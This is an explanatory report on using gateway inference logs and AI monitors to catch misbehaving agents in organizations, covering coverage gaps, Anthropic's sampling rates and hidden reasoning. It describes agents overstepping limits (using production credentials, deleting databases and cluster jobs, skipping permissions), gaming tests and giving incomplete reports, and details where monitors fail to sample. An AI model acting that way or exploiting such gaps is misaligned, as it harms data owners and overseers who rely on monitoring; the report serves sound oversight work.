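# Can centralized inference logs catch misbehaving AI agents inside large organizations?

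## What is a centralized inference log, and what is it meant to catch?

An inference log is a record of the requests that people and programs send to AI models and the replies they receive. Each request and its reply make up a model call, or inference. Many large organizations send their model calls through a single server, called a gateway, which can identify the sender, save a copy of the request and reply, and refuse requests that break a rule. The saved copies form a centralized inference log.

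Security is only one reason to run a gateway. A setup guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists audit logging fourth among five things a gateway provides, after credentials, usage tracking and cost controls. Gateways can handle a lot of traffic. In April 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that its internal engineering systems had sent 20 million requests through the gateway it sells and processed 241 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That is an average of roughly 12,000 tokens per request, or many pages of text.

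Some organizations now want to use such records for more than audits. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work, including more than model calls, and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

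### How an agent works

An agent is an AI model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes this loop. The agent software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request for the software to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. The software does it and sends the result back to the model, which replies again. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user gets that reply as the answer.

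In Anthropic's example, a user tells the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of the code and test files. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes, and it finishes with a short message to the user. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls. A run is everything one agent does on one task; many papers call it a "trajectory" or "transcript."

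The model only produces text, and separate software acts on that text, often on the developer's own computer. For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's command-line coding agent as software that runs on the user's machine.

### Where the gateway sits and what it records

The gateway sits between the agent software and the model provider. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes how this works for its coding agent. Each developer holds a credential issued by the gateway, and the gateway holds the organization's credential for the provider. The gateway checks the developer's credential, applies access and budget rules, and forwards the request. Anthropic advises one key per developer, because a shared key makes it impossible to tell whose usage is whose. Even with separate keys, an agent using a developer's key appears under that developer's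 name.

An agent's tools run outside the gateway. When an agent runs a command on a laptop, the log holds only the model's request for the command and whatever output the agent software reports in the next prompt. Model calls that bypass the gateway may leave no central record, and an organization may also fail to examine the calls it does record. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that METR, an AI evaluation group, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed the calls of subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts.

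A real record has many fields. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* documents those of one gateway, and the ones that matter most for finding misconduct are these:

| What the record holds | Fields in LiteLLM's format |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | ID and email of the key's owner, team, network address |
| Time | Start and end of the call |
| Links between calls | A trace ID shared by related calls; an optional session ID |
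| Model | Name of the model and address of the provider |
| Prompt | Messages sent, including earlier tool results |
| Reply | The model's response, including any tool calls it requests |
| Tool details | Name and arguments of some external tools; sometimes the result |
| Size and cost | Tokens in the prompt and the reply; cost in dollars |
| Automatic checks | Which content filters ran, and whether they flagged or blocked anything |

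Many of these fields can be empty. LiteLLM fills in the session ID only if an administrator has turned on a particular setting, and it leaves identity fields blank when it lacks the information. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes a similar record, with prompt, response, provider, time, status, tokens and cost. Logging is on by default, but a sender can add a line to an individual request to keep the whole entry out of the stored logs, or to leave out only the prompt and response. An entry without the prompt and response can still be used for billing, but it is nearly useless for judging what an agent did.

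### A run that goes wrong

In an invented example, a developer on a company's billing team asks a coding agent to fix a failing test called "refund total". The test fails because the test database rejects the password. The agent looks for another password, finds one for the production database, which holds live customer data, and uses it. The gateway stores five entries, all with the developer's name, the same trace ID and the same model.

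| Call | Time | Prompt tokens | New material in the prompt | Model's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:02:11 | 6,200 | "The refund total test is failing. Please fix it." | Tool call: run the test |
| 2 | 14:02:19 | 6,900 | Test failed: the test database rejected the password | Tool call: search the project for database passwords |
| 3 | 14:02:27 | 7,400 | Two files found: test settings and deployment credentials | Tool call: open the deployment credentials |
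| 4 | 14:02:34 | 7,700 | Contents of the file, including the production administrator's password | Tool call: run the test on the production database with that password |
| 5 | 14:02:48 | 8,300 | Test passed | "The test passes now. The problem was a bad password in the test settings." |

The token counts rise because each prompt repeats the earlier conversation. The gateway records all five calls as successes because its status field covers only the model call, not the agent's work. Opening the credentials file in call 3 is suspicious and could be innocent, but the request in call 4 is misbehavior. The final message is true but omits that the agent ran a test against live data, so a developer who reads only that message will not learn about it.

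Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment, searched unrelated files and found a powerful access token. It used the token to delete the production database and its backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

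### Agents, people and quiet failures

Organizations hope to find three things in such a log. The first is harmful action by an agent, such as deleting data, using a credential without permission or sending files where they should not go. The agent need not intend harm. The invented run is an example, since the agent was plainly trying to finish its task. The evidence can be concrete, because at least one entry contains a request that the organization would forbid.

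The log is also meant to catch misuse by a person, either an employee or an outsider with a stolen account. Suppose the developer had told the agent to open the credentials file and print the password. The tool call in entry 3 would look the same, but the important evidence would now be the instruction, and an investigator would have to find out who typed it and whether that person had a legitimate reason. The key sent with a request identifies the account but not the person using it.

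The third target is covert task deviation, in which an agent pursues something other than its assigned task, or deliberately does the task badly, without saying so. In another version of the run, the agent never opens the credentials file. It weakens the test until it cannot fail and reports that it has fixed the bug. Every tool call is an ordinary edit or test run, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing the work with what the developer asked for. One of Anthropic's risk assessments puts "diffuse sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance spread over many pieces of work, first among its risk pathways.

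The simplest alarms suit some of these targets much better than others. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* presents an add-on that feeds gateway logs into security software sold by Splunk. Its built-in event types cover errors, high token use, activity outside working hours and retries. Those might expose a stolen key that someone is using heavily at night. They would probably miss the invented run, which was short and cheap, happened in the early afternoon and had no failed model calls. Soto also describes searches through prompts and tool calls. A search for credentials files would have a fair chance of catching entry 3, but it would not catch the weakened test.

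### Noticing, reconstructing and stopping

A log can help an organization notice a problem it did not know about, reconstruct one it has already discovered, or stop one in progress. These uses have very different requirements.

Reconstruction is the easiest. Once the billing team knows that a test touched live data, an investigator can search for the developer's name and the time, then read five entries in order. Legal and policy writers have long seen promise in using logs this way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents that automatically record their activities in detail, which human employees do not do.

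Noticing the misbehavior is harder because a person or program must pick this run out of all the others without knowing where to look. Such a program is called a monitor, and today it is often an AI model. Much monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads the log after the agent has acted. Offline monitoring can still limit the damage if someone responds quickly, for example by changing the exposed password.

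Stopping an action requires a check between the model's request and the tool, which a stored record cannot provide. The gateway could hold back reply 4 while a filter examines it, or the agent software could refuse to run the command. Anthropic's software, for example, lets administrators block tool calls before they run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for overseeing agents, treated real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures.

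TheTELL-free usefulness of a log depends partly on how quickly someone reviews it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how AI companies monitor their own coding agents. Where companies give a figure, human review comes around 30 minutes after an interaction ends. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a review half an hour later could have helped with recovery but could not have prevented it. Half an hour is fast for slower harms, such as weeks of poor work on a safety test. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, shorter delays could eventually let OpenAI's internal monitor check actions before they happen.

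### How to measure a monitor

Three numbers describe how well a monitor separates bad runs from harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.

Suppose a monitor reads 100 runs, 10 of them bad. It flags 8 of the bad runs and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its false positive rate is 10%, and its precision is 8 out of 17 flagged runs, or about 47%. Precision also depends on how common bad runs are, so the same monitor can produce mostly false alarms where bad runs are rare.

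In practice, a monitor's precision is much easier to measure than its recall. Reviewers who investigate every alert learn how many were justified, but they don't see the bad runs that the monitor missed. An organization that has seen no misconduct in its log may have well-behaved agents or a monitor with low recall, and it can't tell which from the alerts alone.

Percentages for whole runs and for single model calls are also not comparable. When the unit is the run, a monitor that flags entry 4 of the invented run and ignores the other four entries has caught the run. A monitor that scores each call separately has to score entry 3 without access to the later entries.

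### What security teams already know

Computer security has used central records and automatic alarms for decades. An intrusion detection system is software that watches events on a computer or network for signs of a possible security incident. Software that also tries to stop the incident is an intrusion prevention system. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, lists both outside attackers and authorized users who misuse their privileges as causes of incidents, and notes that many incidents are honest mistakes. The guide is old, but NIST retired a draft revision without finishing it.

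A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from many such systems and other sources, looks for patterns across them and raises alerts. Staff then triage the alerts, deciding which to investigate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that too many false alarms cause "alert fatigue", in which staff miss real incidents or respond late. It also says that SIEMs need continual adjustment by skilled people.

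An inference log with a monitor has the same basic design as traditional security monitoring, and products such as Splunk's add-on put its entries into the same alert queues. The record of security monitoring is therefore good evidence about how people will handle the alerts, since reviewers are equally short of time whatever set off the alarm. It is weaker evidence about detection, because traditional security logs consist largely of short, structured events such as logins and connections, while an inference log can contain the instruction, the agent's explanation and the output of its tools. A capable AI monitor can use that context to tell a repair from a theft, which a rule that counts failed logins cannot do.

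The older systems also depend on where an organization places its sensors. NIST distinguishes network-based systems, which inspect passing traffic, from host-based ones, which watch files and processes on a machine, and it recommends a combination for most environments. A gateway is closer to the network kind. It can record the agent's request to open the credentials file, but confirming that the file was opened requires evidence from the machine itself. Incomplete log collection also leaves blind spots. In the Australian guidance's example, an organization that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, which manage accounts and access, can miss activity on the other two.

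## How much of an organization's AI use reaches the log?

Coverage is the share of an organization's AI use that it both records and examines. An organization can count its directory servers and check that each one sends logs, but its AI use is harder to count because any employee with a browser or an old API key can add to it. Gateway logs alone cannot measure coverage because they omit calls that bypass the gateway.

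The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which described its internal monitoring in April 2026 and again in August. Anthropic is unusual because it builds the models it monitors, trains and tests them on a huge scale, and has more reason than most companies to look for misbehaving agents. Even so, it disclosed two serious gaps in its monitoring, one lasting eleven months.

### Routes around the gateway

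The simplest way around the log is a key that works directly with the model provider. For example, a developer creates one for an experiment, and the company installs a gateway six months later. The experiment's script keeps calling the provider directly, so the company pays for those calls but keeps no copy of the prompts.

API keys, the secret strings that let programs call a model, can also leak. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning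 about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

Personal accounts are harder to trace. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot on a private subscription uses no company key and adds nothing to the company's bill. If they do it on a phone, the request can also bypass the company's network. The amount of unsanctioned use is uncertain. Surveys rely on employees to admit that they broke a rule, and they count people rather than model calls. If half of a company's staff have used a private account at least once, the share of AI activity outside the log could be 1% or 30%.

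Purchased software often contains AI as well. When a customer-support product drafts a reply, the vendor's servers write the prompt and call a model under the vendor's account, so the request doesn't pass through the customer's gateway. Any record belongs to the vendor, and the customer can read it only if the contract allows.

Using a model that runs locally requires no outside call. Some developers publish their models' files, so an employee can download a model and run it on a laptop or a company server. The agent software then sends its prompts to a program on the same machine.

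Companies sometimes exempt test and training environments because the volume is enormous and the actions are supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment walled off from real systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) stated that offline monitoring covered only a minority of sandboxed agent use. The monitoring excluded most evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, although separate monitors covered that training. Tests run by outside firms are even less likely to reach the log, since those firms may use their own agent software and machines. Anthropic's security staff spent the spring of 2026 hardening internal systems, but the company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "What this work missed was evaluations".

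Finally, an agent can start subagents, which make their own model calls. If the software passes on the parent's key and trace ID, the gateway can record those calls and link them to the parent. If a subagent starts with different settings, its calls may go unmonitored. A single unmonitored parent can start dozens of unmonitored subagents.

### Comparing the log with other records

An organization can find many of these gaps by comparing the gateway's totals with someone else's records. Suppose the gateway at the company with the failing refund test counted 900 million tokens in March, but the provider billed for 1,050 million. The difference is 150 million tokens, about 14% of the bill.

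Part of that gap may arise because the provider and the gateway end the month at different hours or count repeated requests differently. The provider's breakdown by key helps to separate the causes. Suppose it attributes 910 million tokens to the gateway's own key. Then 10 million tokens of the gap are a counting difference, and the other 140 million came through two keys that bypass the gateway. An administrator looks them up and finds that a forgotten nightly script uses one and a contractor uses the other.

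The administrator can also compare the provider's list of active keys with the keys that the gateway holds. Unlike a bill, this comparison can reveal a spare key before anyone has used it. Outbound network traffic provides another check, because firewalls and similar systems record which outside addresses each machine contacts. Encryption hides the content of a prompt but usually not its destination. If only the gateway has a reason to contact an AI provider, a connection from any other machine is worth investigating.

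No single comparison covers every route:

| Route | Provider's bill | List of issued keys | Outbound traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company key used directly | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it on the company's network |
| Personal account | No trace | No trace | Reveals it on the company's network |
| AI in purchased software | No trace | No trace | Shows contact with the vendor only |
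| Model run locally | No trace | No trace | May show the original download |
| Test or training environment | Reveals it if the company pays | Reveals it if the company issued the key | Depends on whose network it uses |
| Agent started by another agent | Reveals it if it uses a company key outside the gateway | Same condition | Same condition |

A company that serves its own models has no provider's bill to compare with its log, but it can compare the number of tokens its servers produced with the number in the log. Any such comparison shows how much usage the log missed and perhaps who owns it, but it can't recover the missing prompts.

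### Why credentials matter more than instructions

A rule requiring staff to use the gateway works only when each person remembers and agrees with it. It has no effect on a script someone wrote two years ago, or an agent that finds a provider key in a file and uses it.

Controlling credentials exposes AI use that the log misses. If the company cancels every provider key except the gateway's, the forgotten script fails that night, and its owner notices and gets a gateway credential. Blocking connections to AI providers from every machine except the gateway has the same effect on personal accounts used on the company's network.

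In 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also asked the outside firms that run cybersecurity tests on its models to allow no outside connection except to the model, and to store the keys outside the test environment so that an agent inside cannot find them. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations".

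These measures do little about AI use on a private phone, in a vendor's product or through a model on a laptop. To cover these gaps, an organization needs an inventory of the software on its machines and contract terms that give it access to vendors' records. It also helps to offer an approved tool good enough that employees have little reason to use others.

### The agent that deleted the jobs

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its offline monitoring covered that employee's AI use. The fullest retelling is ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

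The task involved starting subagents. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the main agent launched them with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which lets an agent act without first asking for approval. The subagents were also outside monitoring, so their actions weren't checked beforehand or reviewed afterwards.

One of the agents deleted many jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster). Anthropic found out about the agents because of the damage.

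Anthropic believes that the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Without a log, Anthropic had no early warning and could not establish afterward what the agent had been trying to do. The second task is the easiest use of a log, because investigators already know the damage, time and place.

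The company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permissions. But the gap in coverage remained when the report came out. Offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" within clusters that hold very sensitive resources, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Recorded and examined

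An organization can log a model call without any person or program ever reading it. In April, Anthropic logged most of its evaluation runs but left most of them out of offline monitoring. The August report also excluded some non-coding use, most of which Anthropic logged. Such records can help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they don't alert anyone to it.

Even a call that the monitor examines may never reach a person. In April Anthropic described two incidents, apparently separate from the unlogged one, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later stage that selects cases for human review did not pass them on. Staff read about 50 runs a week.

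Cost is one reason to leave records unread, because an AI monitor has to process the text it judges and an agent's prompts are long. Anthropic therefore uses two monitors. One reads only the model's replies, including the "extended thinking" that a model writes before it answers. The other also reads the prompt, which costs more. Both cover most internal users, but they sample different kinds of traffic at very different rates. The first three columns of the table give the rates thezvi quotes for August, which had not changed since April. The last column is calculated from them.

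| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of 50 such exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | Reply only | All | 100% |
| Other replies with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% | 92% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and reply | 25% | Over 99.9% |
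| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| All traffic, in addition to the above | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently | 1% |

The prompt-and-reply monitor also reads everything that the reply-only monitor flags.

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If so, the worst conduct of the summer occurred in traffic that the company rarely read, while it read coding agents' traffic closely.

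### How a sample of exchanges covers a whole run

Anthropic samples 25% of exchanges. A run usually contains many exchanges, so the monitor checks at least part of more than a quarter of runs.

If the system picks each exchange independently with probability p, the chance that it picks at least one of the n exchanges in a run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 25%, that chance is 76% for a run of 5 exchanges and 94% for a run of 10. When p is 0.2%, the chance reaches 50% at about 350 exchanges.

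A monitor that samples one exchange can also see the earlier steps, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. The prompt of exchange 40, for example, includes the tool calls and results from the previous 39 exchanges, unless the software has shortened the history to save space. According to Anthropic, this is why its 25% sample covers the majority of prompts from the most common agent software.

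The chance of catching a bad action therefore depends on when in the run it happens. Suppose a run has 40 exchanges, all of a kind that Anthropic samples at 25%, and the agent does something forbidden in exchange 30. That exchange and each of the ten after it contain the evidence, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is sampled. If the forbidden action comes in exchange 40, only that exchange contains the evidence, and the chance falls to 25%. This may help explain why, by August, only about half of the tokens from agent software reached the prompt-and-reply monitor at some point.

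Monitoring also covers short runs poorly, for the same reason. In the invented billing run, the agent asked to use the production password in call 4 and finished in call 5. Anthropic's monitoring skips steps that contain no tool call, and call 5 had none, so the prompt-and-reply monitor would have had only one 25% chance to read that request, unless the reply-only monitor had flagged it first. Subagents are also harder to monitor, because a parent agent's later prompts normally include a subagent's final report but not the steps that led to it.

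The monitor can also miss bad actions that it reads. If sampling reaches 80% of bad runs and the monitor flags 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. In April, Anthropic argued that its coverage gaps probably caused a fixed reduction in recall like this one, because it found no evidence that its models could identify the gaps. When it asked the models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, their answers did not include the real ones.

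The multiplication is valid only if bad runs are as likely as harmless ones to be in the sampled traffic. A person or agent that knows which traffic goes unread can put a bad run there, and even a perfect monitor will miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that its system "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". Anthropic withheld the details from the public report.

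Thezvi objects to skipping steps without tool calls. Anthropic reasons that such steps cannot be dangerous, but a model can use them to plan or to try to persuade the user. Thezvi would give every output some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic is close to this, but Anthropic does not apply it consistently. A sample that small would find a behavior that recurs in thousands of runs but would almost certainly miss a single incident.

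### The setting that silenced the alarms

The larger failure in the August report involved traffic that Anthropic had kept but nobody had examined. The traffic came from the company's human feedback platforms, where hired workers talk to models or rate their answers to help train and test them. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called classifiers, meant to block help with biological weapons. The filters blocked nothing on those platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

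About 50,000 people had access to the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, often weakly, and Anthropic now writes that a person seeking such a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a flag, attached to each request, that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of the filters' alerts, so nothing that would have set off a filter reached a reviewer. The conversations were still saved, as The Next Web explains, but the only way to find a dangerous one was to go back through the raw transcripts.

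Anthropic did that after it discovered the problem. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a human had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The counts narrowed quickly:

| Stage of the rescan | Transcripts |
| --- | --- |
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
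| Remaining, all read by staff | 62 |

Staff also read 30 of the deliberate tests, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The rescan is good evidence that the platforms did not contain large amounts of obvious misuse. It is weaker evidence about careful misuse, because staff read only the transcripts that the model had flagged and so could not tell how many harmful ones it had missed. Still, this late check was possible only because the transcripts existed, and Anthropic had nothing to rescan for the deleted jobs.

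The missing alerts might also have been a clue. Hundreds of the flagged transcripts came from people trying to provoke dangerous answers, so working filters should have produced regular alerts. An organization that tracks alerts by source can investigate when a busy platform produces none for a month. It can also control blocking and logging separately, so that an exemption from one doesn't turn off the other.

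Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low. It also believes that the discovery of the gap makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

### Wider coverage from August 31

On August 31, 2026, about two weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. The change followed the summer's cybersecurity-evaluation incidents. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally run automated reviews afterward on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

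It also added a classifier that watches its cybersecurity evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. Some of those environments stayed paused pending manual review or an updated version.

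This is a substantial improvement on the coverage in the August report, but the size of the improvement is unclear because Anthropic did not say what "most" leaves out and published no new sampling rates with the announcement. Outside checks have also been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the August report. They expect different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access to information.

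## What can be read from a record of model calls, and what is missing?

Even if an organization logged every model call, it would have only a record of text, while the damage happens in databases, files and accounts. The invented billing run, in which a coding agent used a production password to get a test to pass, shows how much that record can differ from the damage.

### Words and effects

If the gateway stored the five entries in full and nobody has altered them, an investigator can see from the prompts that the model had the developer's request, the database error and the contents of the credentials file when it replied. The replies contain everything the model wrote back, including the exact command it requested in call 4. The investigator can also see that the developer never asked for the production database in this run.

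The entries don't show whether the test ran on live data. The words "Test passed" in call 5 came from the agent software, which may have run the command in a sandbox or kept only the last line of the output. Even if "Test passed" is accurate, it doesn't show what the test did. A refund test might create a refund, check the total and delete the refund. If the deletion failed, a real customer would have a refund that appears nowhere in the log. If the developer had closed the laptop after call 4, there would have been no next prompt, so the log would not contain the test result.

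Scripts widen the gap between what the log records and what happens. If an agent writes a script to clear out old test refunds and schedules it to run every night, the log contains the script and the scheduling request, but the script can then run for a year without another model call. If the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the log may contain only the script's name, because the model doesn't have to read a script to have the software run it.

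Permission is also missing from the record. The database's owner may have approved the test in a meeting or a support ticket, and neither passes through the gateway. Still, the recorded context can often show that an action had no support. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a check that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request, the tool's documentation and the earlier steps. It looks for evidence supporting the choice of tool, the details filled in, and the agent's reading of an unclear request. On misaligned runs in one benchmark, the check's error rate was 2.1%, against 44.3% for a model only asked to judge the call. On a second benchmark, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%.

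In the billing run, the password clearly came from the file the agent opened in call 3. The agent's doubtful step was reading "Please fix it" as permission to touch live data. A monitor can reasonably flag that step, but only someone who knows the company's rules can say whether the developer had permission.

### The reasoning that customers don't receive

The reasoning that many models write before they reply could be the most useful text to an investigator. The tool call would be identical whether the agent mistook the production database for a test copy or recognized live data and went ahead anyway, but the reasoning before call 4 might show which happened.

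The largest US providers don't give customers the model's raw reasoning. For Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but with the newest models the agent software has to ask for it. Otherwise the reply contains an empty field in place of the summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request so the model can continue from it.

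McCanna found entries with a 600-character signature and no reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves to disk. McCanna advises knowing this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

Similarly, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2, says that the interface returns opaque or encrypted reasoning items and a count of the tokens used, but not the raw text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older o3 and o4-mini, says that users see only summaries of the reasoning. Even those summaries could be missing. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from staff called this expected under certain conditions, particularly when a request included tools, as agents' requests nearly always do. The reply added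 that OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are the main exception. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who serve its open model to return the raw reasoning by default.

| Model | Readable reasoning in a customer's log | What else the reply carries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's newest models | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted copy of the full reasoning |
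| OpenAI's hosted models | No raw text; summaries documented for o3 and o4-mini | Opaque or encrypted items; token count |
| Google's Gemini, as of May 2026 | A summary, which may be empty | Encrypted signature for each step of thought |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | Full text, if the serving software returns it | Depends on the serving software |

The Gemini row is based on Google's *Gemini thinking*, which predates Gemini 4. A gateway can hide these differences. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes a single standard field for the reasoning each provider returns, so it may hold raw text from one model and a summary from another.

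Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts reasoning to hinder distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. The company has also closed some ways around the encryption. Several of its newest models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the ordinary reply. On some of them, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use the encrypted copy. If an investigator replays a stored run with those models through an unrelated account, the interface drops the reasoning.

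An AI developer can read its own models' full reasoning. The cheaper of Anthropic's two internal monitors reads each reply together with that reasoning. A company that buys the same model can copy the monitor's design, but it doesn't have the full reasoning to feed into it. Results from AI developers' own monitoring may therefore overstate what their customers can achieve, especially where the evidence is a stated intention rather than a forbidden command. The missing reasoning matters less when the tool call is enough to show misbehavior by itself, as in call 4. Even full reasoning would not settle every case, because a model that conceals its aims may also leave them out of its reasoning.

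### Which agent, and which run?

Suppose three programs use the developer's key: the coding agent, a second agent that reviews each change, and a script that summarizes error reports. In the minute after 14:02, the gateway stores five entries from the coding agent and four from the reviewing agent. All nine list the same developer and model. An investigator who treats them as one run may blame the reviewing agent for opening the credentials file.

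A separate key for each agent solves most of this. Labels can solve the rest, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how programs record their own activity, now defines a set of labels for AI. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can link to the operation that started it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single model calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds agents, workflows and tools. A subagent's spans can then be nested under those of its parent agent. Honeycomb, which sells software for reading such records, requires a conversation ID on every span in a conversation and tells customers to give each agent its own name.

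The tool span records that the agent software ran a tool, not just that the model requested it. But that software normally writes the span itself, so if it is faulty or compromised, the span can be missing or wrong.

The OpenTelemetry standard is still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 added workflows and reasoning tokens. The agent conventions still have the status "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording a conversation ID when the software has one "readily available", so some entries will lack it. This has caused problems for developers of Drupal, a web publishing system. In Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, they complain that every program displaying a run needs its own way to work out which calls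 belong together. One update introduced a new label that no existing program could read.

Without an ID, an investigator can often rebuild a run from the text. Each tool call has an identifier, which the next prompt repeats beside the result. The investigator takes the tool call in one reply, finds the prompt that repeats it, and does the same with the reply to that prompt, until a reply has no tool call. This would sort the nine entries into two chains. A subagent begins with a fresh prompt, but its instructions usually match something its parent wrote.

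The method fails when the agent software replaces older steps with a summary or when the history stays with the provider. For example, OpenAI lets a request refer to the previous response by its ID instead of repeating the conversation. The gateway then receives only the newest material, and an investigator has to follow the IDs from entry to entry to reconstruct the rest. If an entry is missing, so is that part of the conversation. Checking a sample of calls also becomes less effective, because a monitor that reads only exchange 40 no longer gets the 39 before it.

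### Joining the log to other records

In the billing run, evidence of the effects would come from the laptop, the company network and the database. Their records might fill the 14 seconds between calls 4 and 5 like this:

| Time | Source | What it recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:34 | Inference log | Model requests the test on the production database |
| 14:02:38 | Laptop | Agent software starts the test program |
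| 14:02:39 | Network | Laptop connects to the production database |
| 14:02:39 | Database | Administrator account logs in from the laptop's address |
| 14:02:41 | Database | Administrator account creates a $40 refund |
| 14:02:44 | Database | Attempt to delete the refund fails |
| 14:02:48 | Inference log | Prompt contains "Test passed" |

The database records only an administrator account that several people may use, and the inference log doesn't record the refund. Combining the two links a developer's agent to a real $40 mistake. For agents that work in cloud services, the provider's activity log can serve the same purpose as the database.

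Matching by time and address is unreliable. If a laptop's clock is a minute slow, the login can be matched to the wrong run, and many machines may share one network address. Matching is more reliable if the agent software attaches the run's ID to everything it starts and each agent has its own database account.

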